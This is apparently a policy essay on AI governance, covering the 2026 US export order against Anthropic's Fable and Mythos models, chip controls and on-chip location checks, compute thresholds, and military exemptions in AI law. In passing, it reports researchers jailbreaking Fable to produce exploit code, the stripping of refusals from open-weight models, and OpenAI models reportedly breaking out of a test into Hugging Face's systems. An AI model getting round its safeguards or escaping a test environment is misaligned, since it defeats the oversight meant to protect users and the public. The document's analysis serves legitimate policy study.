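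A ban on hosting models whose refusals were deliberately removed would be easy to apply to people who advertise the removal, but harder to apply to everyone else. A site that deleted every model that failed a refusal test would also delete some that never refused much in the first place, as Mistral's score before alteration suggests. Researchers who study dangerous behaviour also need some of the models that such a test would remove.

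Taking down models could still reduce some crimes. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Removing those models would at least hinder casual offenders.

Companies that run open-weight models for customers are easier to regulate than sites that only offer downloads, because they can filter requests, keep records and ban users. OpenRouter connects its customers to more than 60 providers, and a government could identify those within its jurisdiction and require them to use these safeguards. This requirement would cover much of the traffic behind the 61 per cent figure, but it would miss people who run models themselves. Compressed versions of many models now run on an ordinary home computer.

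## Can control of chips and hosted models succeed where encryption controls failed?

A government can control hosted AI models far more effectively than it controlled encryption. In June 2026 one letter from the US Commerce Department was enough to take two of the world's most capable models offline within hours. Nobody could have done that to the encryption program PGP, because users already had their own copies. Control of chips is also more promising than control of software was, but it weakens as developers learn to build capable models with less computing.

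### Comparing AI with four other technologies

Vermeer compared encryption with nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering to find what makes a technology easy or hard to govern. The table's first four columns give his judgements. The last two, which are not his, cover the same questions for AI.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Most capable hosted AI | Downloaded AI model |
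|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model |
| Military and civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling | No | No | Yes | Not to run or alter one |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Few |

A downloaded model has most of the features that made the encryption controls fail. People can copy it for almost nothing, and most of them want it for ordinary reasons. Vermeer warns policymakers against relying heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

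A hosted model in a large data centre looks more like nuclear technology than encryption does. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that ever acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up. Nuclear secrets leaked and no one could take them back, so governments concentrated on things they could find and count, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. Inspectors can count AI chips too, but they also have to find out how the chips are being used, because the same chip can run a customer-service program or help design a weapon.

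For AI that is both dangerous and cheap to build, Vermeer suggests learning from genetic engineering. In the early 1970s scientists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them after a 1975 conference agreed on safety rules. Everyone observed the pause, but the researchers were a small community arguing about a fairly narrow technical risk. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, in breach of his country's regulations, and colleagues who knew of the work had not stopped him. A public call in 2023 to pause AI development failed at once, and even many of its signatories ignored it.

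Key escrow is a poor comparison for many AI safeguards because it worked against the user. A filter that blocks instructions for making a virus barely affects an accountant or a novelist. Other filters inconvenience users more. Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity filters on its Fable 5 model to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Most of the inconvenience fell on programmers, who are also the people best able to switch to a downloadable model.

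### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer, and only a small group of approved organisations could use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, then found a way round Fable's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

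After the government learned of the findings, Anthropic received a letter on 12 June from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* contrasts this with the administration's policy in May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw a Biden-era rule on AI exports because the rule would have "stifled American innovation".

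In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters story relayed by Kim Minpyo (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a more immediate reason. He said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. An official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

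Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions another possible motive. Officials may have feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and could copy its abilities, but that account rests on a single source.

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow trick, essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tested on the single exploit could reproduce it, including a small Claude model and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

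These tests are good evidence that the code in Amazon's report was not unusual, but weaker evidence about what a patient attacker could have done with the same method. Anthropic, however, maintains that the method unlocked none of Mythos's unusual abilities. Lutnick's letter contained no technical details, so outsiders could not compare the two sides' evidence.

The government eased the order on 26 June by letting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos. It lifted all the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to major new models and to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. DW, the German broadcaster,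 reports that Lutnick cited commitments of this kind when he lifted the order.

Many security specialists thought the shutdown had mainly hurt defenders. Nearly 80 asked the government to reverse it, and a researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* said Amazon's staff had only been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". Other critics objected more to the procedure. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) points out that the government had no standard way to assess such a risk and no milder remedy to try first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* blames the lack of a comprehensive federal law, which leaves officials to improvise with powers meant for other purposes.

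Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that the defence secretary, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order. This made the order look like a punishment to some observers. Anthropic did not object to the power itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models, provided outside experts assessed them and the law prevented political favouritism.

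### Is using a hosted model an export?

The 1990s export rules covered encryption programs that people sent abroad. In June 2026 the government went further and treated the use of a hosted AI model as an export, even though the model never left its owner's computers and customers received only its answers, not its weights or source code.

The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the order in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will get hold of an item. The second allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The firm knows of no earlier case in which the department used these grounds to require a licence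 for every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose.

The department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over remote access. The bill suggests that the department does not already have that authority.

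The government's best answer may be that regular access gradually hands over the model itself through distillation, in which someone sends the model a huge number of questions and trains a copycat on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the regulations already deal with a similar risk in ordinary software. With a lot of work, an expert can reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

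A rule covering only model weights would be easier to defend legally, but it would mostly affect foreign staff and do little about ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, and they argue that a ban on foreign nationals excludes most of the engineers. That overstates the effect, since many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. Still, the ban could have stopped some of the people who knew how to fix the filters from working on them.

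A company that used Fable and had employees in Canada sued on 23 June. It argued in part that the model and its answers are informational materials, which would give them some of the protection American law gives to books and films. The programmers who sued over encryption in the 1990s made a related claim about source code.

### What the order achieved

The order worked much faster than the encryption controls. The government obtained a shutdown in hours and a specific repair in 18 days from a company that could update the only copies of the model. The investigation of PGP's author lasted more than a year, and the program stayed available throughout. A law requiring companies to keep certain filters on hosted models could rely on the same ability to update every copy, without shutting anything down.

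But foreign customers also learned that they could lose access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski report that President Macron of France publicly said European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Competitors took advantage of the episode, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Open models were released within days of the order, and Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised its new model as free of export-control risk. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted independence. CEPA, a Washington think tank, expects the damage to American suppliers' reputation to be hard to undo.

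Woodward and Rogoyski compare this reaction with the history of satellite navigation. The United States could deny GPS to other countries in a crisis, so Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived its own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe did this despite decades of alliance with Washington. Customers who want an alternative to a hosted American model can get one much sooner, because they can download a Chinese model. Each emergency shutdown may therefore reduce the number of foreign customers the US government can cut off next time.

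### Chip export controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and later extended the restrictions to other countries through which chips might reach China. Chips are easier to control than programs because a factory has to make each chip and users cannot copy it.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts US computing power at about nine times China's. The controls probably explain part of that gap, but American companies have also spent enormous sums on data centres.

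Chinese models are much closer to American ones than this ratio might suggest. In British government tests of hacking ability, a leading Chinese open-weight model trailed the best hosted models by only four to seven months. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls backfired by forcing Chinese companies to build cheaper and more efficient systems. They may be partly right, but every developer benefits from spending less on computing, and nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if their makers could have bought all the chips they wanted.

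A country with a severe shortage of chips can still have enough to train one excellent model. Nvidia's H100, which the United States restricts, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, about 32,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three months, and about 3,200 could complete one of 10²⁵. The shortage matters more afterwards, when millions of people want to use the model. Parrack argues that extra computing power lets a country run more experiments at once and put more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. Chip controls are therefore better at limiting how much AI a rival can use than at keeping it from having a good model.

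By the same arithmetic, even modest smuggling matters. The known cases involve at least $160 million worth of restricted chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, trivial next to the American total but enough to finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about two months. The buyers may never have put these chips in one place, but the true amount of smuggling is surely larger. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a grey market growing faster than the agencies trying to contain it, and concludes that people will get round any single point of control.

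China is also trying to rely less on American chips. After Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying it, even though it was better than the Chinese chips they could get. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a sign that China is not racing to build the most capable AI at any cost. It could equally be a sensible precaution by a government that expects to be cut off again. Either way, Chinese chipmakers get customers they might otherwise have lost, and Washington loses some of its ability to set conditions.

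### Checks and limits inside the chip

Besides requiring a licence when a chip is sold, governments could require the chip to help prove where it is, or to stop working if its owner breaks the rules.

For a location check, the manufacturer puts a different secret key in each chip. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 750 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. If a company in Singapore secretly sent its chips to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, each reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 30 milliseconds, and about 45 over ordinary optical fibre.

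Someone hiding a chip's location can delay its reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one might only mean that the network is busy. The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, a distance that adds only a millisecond or two to the reply time.

Location checks on chips are close to practical use. In December 2025, Nvidia described optional software that could report where a customer's chips were. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location checks on exported AI chips.

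Limiting what a chip can do is a larger step. Under one proposal, a chip would count its operations and stop when it had used up an allowance, unless it received a new licence signed with the regulator's key. Another would limit how fast large groups of chips can exchange data. Training a big model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas many smaller jobs can run on a few. But this limit would also slow the everyday work of honest companies that train large models, and a cheater might find training methods that need less communication.

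None of these features would help with chips that are already in use, unless the owners agreed to install new software. Those chips would make up a smaller share of total computing power as the industry grew. If the total doubled every year, chips sold before a rule took effect would make up half of it after one year and an eighth after three. But better training methods let people do more with the old chips.

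The owner of a chip can also attack it in private indefinitely. Clipper's designers relied on tamper-resistant hardware too, but they only had to protect a phone device, while a government that wanted to unlock AI chips could assign a whole laboratory to the task. If every chip has its own key, extracting one unlocks only that chip, but a flaw in the chips' shared software could unlock them all. Surprise inspections of data centres would help, since thousands of chips need a large building and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide, but the host country would have to let the inspectors in.

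Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who blocked the renewals could shut down data centres that hospitals and banks depend on. Key escrow had the same weakness. A location check is much safer, since a failed check need only prompt an inspection.

States that make their own chips can leave these features out. They can also advertise the omission, as foreign encryption companies did in the 1990s when they called American products crippled. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking or shut-off features, which the company denied. A mandate would make that suspicion true and give foreign buyers another reason to prefer Chinese chips, though probably not a decisive one while American chips are so much better.

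### Why computing thresholds miss capable models

Many laws, like the EU's AI Act, single out models by the amount of computing used to train them, which developers can estimate beforehand. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the closed weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before its main obligations took effect.

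The Biden rule would not have covered the weights of most Claude models released in 2026. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes a December 2026 statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, that most of these models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some with far fewer. The models below that threshold included some that advanced the state of the art.

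The statement does not settle how much computing the very best models need. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, another user pointed out that "most" leaves room for Fable and Mythos to have used more. A threshold of 10²⁶ might still catch a few of the most dangerous models but would miss others close behind them.

McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better methods. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computing to reach a given level of ability. A model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 10²⁵ after two years, and a fixed threshold would no longer cover it. The 40-bit limit on encryption also stayed fixed while technology improved, until the encryption it allowed was too weak to protect anyone. A fixed computing threshold fails differently, by becoming too high to cover the models it was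 written for.

Regulators also have trouble deciding which computation to count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its AI Act, 90 to 99 per cent of training computation went into pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Developers now rely much more on later training in step-by-step reasoning, on text written by other models, and on distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers. The small model can learn a great deal this way, but a rule that counts only its own training computation will treat it as harmless.

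Governing AI through chips would be harder if 10²⁵ operations were enough to train a dangerous model. Inspectors would have to watch clusters of a few thousand chips as well as the giant ones, and there are many more of the smaller clusters. The proposal discussed in the post by backslashN would face this problem, because it would let developers publish better training methods on the assumption that governments were watching every data centre large enough to use them.

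When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it described the threshold of 10²⁶ as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, the figure the EU already uses. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much it speeds up AI research. He thinks relying on 10²⁶ alone had already left a serious incident outside the rules in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems.

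*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pre-training loss, a measure closer to ability than the amount of computing used. Loss shows how well a model predicts text before its later training, so it reflects better methods as well as extra computing. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested that each laboratory set limits based partly on loss and wait to cross them until it could better understand and monitor its models. But loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in the later stages, including much of its skill at writing code. A regulator could use computing or loss to choose which models to examine first, but would still have to test what each can do.

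## Whom do current AI laws exempt?

Current AI laws rarely apply to armies or intelligence agencies, so even a regulator with a good test for dangerous models usually can't apply it to them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the places it studied. Governments often don't publish the rules they use in these fields instead, so outsiders can't tell whether any exist.

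AI laws leave out military and government uses in different ways. The EU's AI Act explicitly excludes military and security purposes. China regulates AI services offered to the public, so an army's internal system needs no exemption. California's definition of a catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities.

### The EU's military exemption

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on providers, who develop an AI system and sell it or put it into use, and on deployers, who use one in their work. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from the whole Act. It also exempts systems that stay outside the EU if their output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes, as when an American company analyses satellite pictures on its own servers for the Polish army. The Act leaves national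 security to the member states, even when they hire a company to do the work.

The word "exclusively" restricts suppliers much more than armies. Under Recital 24, a passage from the Act's preamble that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a company that sells the same system to an army and a police force must make it comply with the Act. The army can still use that system for military purposes without following the Act. An army can also buy a civilian product and use it for military purposes outside the Act, with or without modifying it.

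The exemption therefore depends on what the system is used for, regardless of who uses it. The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a private company that an intelligence agency hires to identify people in public places in real time. If the purpose is to gather intelligence for national security, the Act does not apply. It does apply to police who use such a system to solve crimes or prevent threats to public security, and to Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies.

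The military parts of the clause mention only AI systems. The Act treats a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, separately from systems built with it, and its exemptions for scientific research and for testing before release explicitly cover models as well as systems. A company that sells a model to the public therefore seems to keep its duties for that model even if its largest customer is a defence ministry. A model built for one army alone is a harder case. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly, but a government would probably reply that a model built for its army is a matter of national security.

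The Act also does not help a supplier limit how an army uses its product. A European AI company that refuses a military use can rely only on its contract, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

### A surveillance tool lent to the police

Suppose a company builds a face-recognition system only for an army, which uses it to watch for foreign agents near its bases. The AI Act does not require the company to assess the system's risks, document the training data or show a regulator anything.

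A city's police force then borrows the system for a weekend to look for pickpockets at a festival. Even temporary use for law enforcement brings the system under the Act. According to the European Commission, the police would have to verify that it complies before using it. The preamble places this duty on whoever uses the system for the new purpose, so the army and the company need not have prepared for it. The police may struggle to verify compliance if the army has classified the technical documents.

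The rules also depend on how the police use the system. The Act bans them from using it to identify people in real time in public places, except to find certain victims, prevent imminent threats such as a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes, which do not include pickpocketing. For a permitted search, the police still need a national law that allows it, an assessment of its effect on people's rights and, normally, advance approval from a judge or an independent authority.

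If the police waited until Monday and ran the system on recorded footage, the ban on live identification would not apply. The Act would class the system as high-risk, which requires providers and users to meet detailed requirements for data quality, documentation and human oversight, among other things. But those requirements do not start until December 2027, so in December 2026 the police could search the recording without meeting them, although data protection law would still apply.

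When the police return the system, the army can use it outside the Act again. If an intelligence agency had borrowed it instead, to look for a terrorist in the same festival crowd, the Act would never have applied.

### Which EU rules apply in December 2026

The high-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators explained that technical standards were late and that some countries had not yet set up the required authorities. The amending law left the military exemption unchanged.

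The law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), gives a later deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. This deadline probably applies to systems already on the market when the main requirements begin.

Other parts of the Act already apply. The first bans, including the one on live face recognition by police, have applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. New systems that generate text, pictures or sound have had to mark their output since 2 August 2026, and older ones since 2 December. About a year after the bans began to apply, no authority had announced any enforcement action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

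A ban that began on 2 December 2026 covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The ban comes closer than most of the Act to requiring a safeguard in the product itself. A provider can break it by selling a general image generator that foreseeably makes such pictures and lacks reasonable measures to stop them. The European Union lists refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible measures.

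The measures have to account for foreseeable ways of getting around them, but only those that need no "significant technical modification". It is unclear how this applies to open-weight models. Retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals is a technical modification, but it is so quick and cheap that a regulator might not consider it significant.

The ban on child sexual abuse material also has an exemption. National law can let investigators generate such material for criminal cases and let testers check whether a model's safeguards work. This exemption is much narrower than the military one because it covers particular tasks that someone can later describe to a court.

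### The Council of Europe convention

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention that commits governments to making the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not cover national defence. Governments also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. The exemption in the EU's AI Act has no such condition.

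The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, including the United States and Britain. By October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

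The convention cannot take effect until at least three months after the fifth ratification. Even if four more countries had ratified in late October, the earliest possible date would have been February 2027.

The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. Defence contractors outside the Act will therefore probably also be outside the EU's main way of carrying out the convention.

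### Federal and state rules in the United States

American federal policy treats national security systems separately from other government systems. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued M-25-21, a memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. It requires agencies that rely on AI for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety to test the system first, assess its impact, monitor it and ensure that a human can intervene. A senior official can waive some of these steps in writing, for instance if they would seriously obstruct the agency's work.

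The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems. Federal law defines these as systems that handle classified information, that are used in intelligence work, code-breaking, military command or weapons, or that are critical to a military or intelligence mission. The last category excludes routine business such as payroll and logistics. The memorandum could therefore cover software that calculates soldiers' pay, but it would not cover software that helps choose targets. The Biden administration wrote a separate framework for national security systems in October 2024. A president can change or withdraw either document without asking Congress.

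The June 2026 executive order provides for voluntary review of AI models before release. Officials can see a model early if its developer cooperates, but a developer that declines breaks no rule, so the order has little need for exemptions.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not require any particular safeguard.

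SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A company's plan can therefore leave out what might go wrong when the armed forces lawfully use its model. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. If such a contract required secrecy about an incident, the company might not have to report it.

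Anthropic says most of its 2026 models fell below SB 53's computing threshold, so for ordinary users the threshold may be a larger gap in the law than the federal exemptions.

New York's RAISE Act similarly requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited universities when they do academic research.

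### China's rules for public services

China requires more specific safeguards than the American states do. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Since September 2025, separate rules have required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's data.

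A 2024 technical standard shows how an assessor can measure how often a model refuses. The company prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Many of the forbidden subjects are political, however, so the test partly measures how well the model censors.

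China's generative AI rules protect the public in mainland China. They explicitly exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. An army running a model on its own network does not offer it to the public either, so it seems to be exempt even without a clause about the military. A separate law, the Data Security Law, makes the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, responsible for writing the rules for military data. The generative AI rules also give little protection to people in other countries who download a Chinese model, beyond whatever refusals the developer left in the weights.

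| Rule | Required safeguards | Exempt users or uses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans on some practices, marked output, duties for general-purpose models, controls on high-risk systems | Military, defence and national security uses | Partly in force; high-risk requirements start in December 2027 |
| Council of Europe convention | Human rights principles for governments to put into practice | National defence; national security, with conditions | Not in force |
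| US memorandum M-25-21 | Tests, impact assessments and human oversight in federal agencies | National security systems | Issued April 2025 |
| US order of June 2026 | None; review before release is voluntary | Any developer that declines | No duty to enforce |
| California SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports | Models below 10²⁶ operations; lawful federal activity | In force since January 2026 |
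| New York RAISE Act | Published safety plans, incident reports | Smaller developers; university research | Starts January 2027 |
| Chinese generative AI rules | Security assessment, algorithm filing, labels | Systems not offered to the mainland public | In force since August 2023; labels since September 2025 |

### The argument over the EU exemption

EU legislators had limited room to avoid an exemption, because the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act's preamble adds that international law is better suited to regulating lethal force, and that security agencies have their own operational needs and national rules.

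Secrecy is also a reasonable concern, because a public description of the faces or voices that an intelligence agency can recognise would help the people it is looking for. But the AI Act has a solution for the police that is milder than an exemption. They can register many high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU's database. Legislators could have considered something similar for some security uses, if the treaties allowed it.

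Defenders of the exemption also point out that armies already have to follow rules. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify says that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". This is surely true of a missile's guidance software, but armies write such standards mainly to make sure that their equipment works. The standards may do little to protect someone whom a surveillance system mistakes for a suspect.

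Outside checks are weak even where the EU pays for the technology. The European Defence Fund has put €18 million into FaRADAI, a project on military AI that works with little data, and €13.5 million into EU-GUARDIAN, which automates the response to cyberattacks on military networks. According to Besliu, no single EU institution has the authority to track such systems after a project ends.

Vogiatzoglou (2024), in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues against the exemption on legal grounds. One objection is that national security, which is exempt, has not been clearly distinguished from public security, which is not. The EU's Court of Justice has defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for example against terrorism, and EU law describes public security in much the same terms. The court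 distinguishes the two by how serious and specific the threat is, but a company designing a system can hardly know that years in advance.

Governments have a reason to choose the label that carries the broader exemption. Critics fear that some will label border control as national security. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a case in which governments used the national security label to avoid EU oversight.

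The other objection comes from *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment on laws requiring phone and internet companies to keep customer data. The court held that EU law does not cover what a state does for national security on its own, but does apply when the state imposes duties on private companies. The AI Act does not make this distinction, and its exemption applies whatever type of entity does the work. If an intelligence agency ordered a phone company to search its customers' traffic with AI, the judgment would bring the order under EU law, but the Act would exempt the AI system. Vogiatzoglou argues that the court's reading of the treaties should prevail over the Act.

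That argument is more convincing for data protection law than for the AI Act. In 2020 the court was interpreting an older privacy law with its own scope clause, and legislators do not have to regulate every private contractor they have the power to regulate. The judgment means that the phone company in this example would still have to obey data protection law and respect fundamental rights. It would not help much with software that handles no personal data, such as a drone's navigation system.

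The court could narrow the exemption more easily by reading it strictly, as it usually does when governments invoke security to escape EU law. It could require a serious and specific threat and treat everything else as public security. A government would then have to justify using face recognition at the border, for example, and could not just assert that the border matters to national security. Until someone brings a case, the Commission and national authorities decide how strictly to apply the clause, and their approaches may differ between countries.

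Human rights law still applies. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, so a person wronged by a secret AI system could eventually take their government to the European Court of Human Rights, though in practice they would first have to find out that the system existed.

Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will build separate systems to use the exemption, because the security market may be too small to pay for a second version. This is plausible for general software such as chatbots and translation tools, which a company would rather build once and sell to everyone. It is less plausible for targeting or interception tools, because they have few civilian buyers and European governments are now spending more on defence. Even a product that complies when sold can lose its safeguards later, since the Act does not stop an army from removing them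 for military use.

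## What happens when a military asks a supplier to remove its limits?

A military that is exempt from AI law may still be bound by its supplier's limits, but only if the supplier refuses to remove them and the military has no other supplier. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove the last two limits in its military terms. Anthropic refused, and the department excluded its products as a risk to national security. The department still got AI for any lawful use because Anthropic's competitors agreed to provide it, some with conditions.

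### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret projects. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

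Most of this work used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Their usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

These two limits existed only in the contract. The commercial version of Claude has monitors that can step in when they detect harmful activity, but the monitor in Claude Gov could only record risk scores. Anthropic could not see those scores or the military's prompts, so if soldiers had broken the terms, it would have had to learn about it from someone else.

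In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the defence department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let department staff and contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

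The military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January made the talks harder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of the later appeal ruling, cites media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the operation. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, took this as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic had tried to prevent it.

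On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he would designate the company a supply chain risk unless it accepted all lawful uses by five o'clock on 27 February. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later said these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

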